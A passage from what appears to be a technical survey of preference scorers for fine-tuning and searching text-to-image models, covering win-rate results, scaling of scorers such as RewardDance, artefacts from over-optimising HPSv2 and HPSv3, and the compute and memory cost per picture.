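| Plus unwanted additions, strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
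| Same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Same, with detectors as a bonus | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the best models with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and comes from a single training run. Gemini also chose the best checkpoint of each run on the same prompts, which makes all the figures somewhat too high.

The checks mattered more than the new scorer. Before model averaging, they raised the result by about 12 to 14 points with either preference score, while replacing PickScore with Arena's scorer added between 1 and 8 points. The final PickScore version even did better under a second judge, GPT-5.4, winning 62.3% of its comparisons while the Arena version won 57.2%. Training the scorer on more votes helped slowly. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with 5.6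 million.

The veto clearly beat the bonus, but it did not raise the overall win rate above that of the model without detectors. It changed which comparisons the model won, with more wins for clean lettering and for following the prompt.

Human votes on the leaderboard confirm the overall gain. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,190 without the veto and to 1,202 after averaging the two models. The full gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The last 12 points are within the margin of error, so the votes don't show that people noticed the veto. Ideogram 4, a stronger base model, gained only 20 points, or about a 53% win rate.

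The checklists and the veto could work in best-of-n without fine-tuning, since they need only finished pictures. The photorealism detector compares each picture with one from the original model, and in refinement it could use the unoptimised picture for that comparison. But such detectors catch only faults that someone has already noticed, and a different search may produce new faults.

### Do larger scorers resist gaming?

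Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, trained scorers with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each compares two pictures, and its score is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether one is better. The team used them to fine-tune two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. For a test at inference time, it ran a search over denoising paths with a simpler version that scores one picture at a time. People then checked whether the pictures showed the main elements of 240 prompts, with a maximum score of 100:

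| Scorer size | FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | Seedream 3.0, fine-tuned | Seedream 3.0, search at inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

This is good evidence that larger scorers help pictures match their prompts, including at inference time. The evidence that they resist gaming is weaker. *RewardDance* bases that conclusion on scores late in fine-tuning, which still varied widely with large scorers but converged with small ones. Wide variation can mean that the generator still makes varied pictures, but it can also come from a noisy scorer. Human raters judged only how well the pictures matched their prompts, so their ratings would not have revealed oversaturation.

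Training the 8-billion-parameter scorer on written explanations raised Seedream's fine-tuned result from 81.6 to 83.6. The scorer gives its answer before its reasons, so the system can read the probability of "yes" without waiting for an explanation. *Pref-GRPO* also uses a reasoning model, which compares pictures in pairs. FLUX.1-dev kept its original style after fine-tuning with this method, whereas fine-tuning with UnifiedReward's scores for individual pictures had made its output unnaturally dark. The reasoning may not explain the improvement, because both the model and the form of the judgement changed.

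*HPSv3* compares four scorers by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 updates with each. Training with HPSv2 added meaningless accessories, spots of light and objects the prompt didn't mention. Training with HPSv3 produced more natural colours and far fewer additions. The comparison consists of example pictures without ratings. Longer training with HPSv3 also adds people the prompt didn't ask for, as the chef's hat example showed.

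In *HPSv3++*, 12 annotators compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image, one fine-tuned with HPSv3 and the other with its successor, HPSv3++. Across 100 prompts, they preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. They did not see images from the original model, so the result shows that HPSv3++ is a better training signal than HPSv3, but not that either scorer improved the original model.

### The cost per picture

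A large scorer needs little computation compared with a large generator. The work in one pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the small patches these networks divide a picture into. HPSv3 has 7 billion parameters and processes 256 picture tokens, while FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion and processes about 4,100 at every denoising step. One HPSv3 score therefore takes about 4% of the work of a single step, or less than 0.2% of the work of a 28-step picture. With a small one-step generator, scoring could take as long as making the picture.

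Memory is a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, HPSv3's weights take up 14 gigabytes and those of the largest RewardDance scorer take up 52, compared with about 2 for PickScore. Gradient ascent also has to store the scorer's intermediate results, so the largest scorers are much easier to use for selection than for gradient ascent.

Writing a critique takes longer than producing a single score. The critiques in *RationalRewards* take about 0.4 seconds each, which adds about 38 seconds for 96 candidates if the system handles them one at a time. TextNorm takes little extra compute with PickScore, because the system encodes the image once and compares it with each prompt's vector. ImageReward combines text and image inside the network, so every contrasting prompt needs another pass.

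Pairwise scorers need many more judgements as the number of candidates grows. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 judgements, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders, and 96 candidates take 4,560 in one order. A knockout tournament among those 96 takes only 95, but one wrong judgement can eliminate the best picture. A system can also use PickScore to shortlist a few candidates and run the slower checks on those, although the checks can't recover a good picture left off the shortlist.
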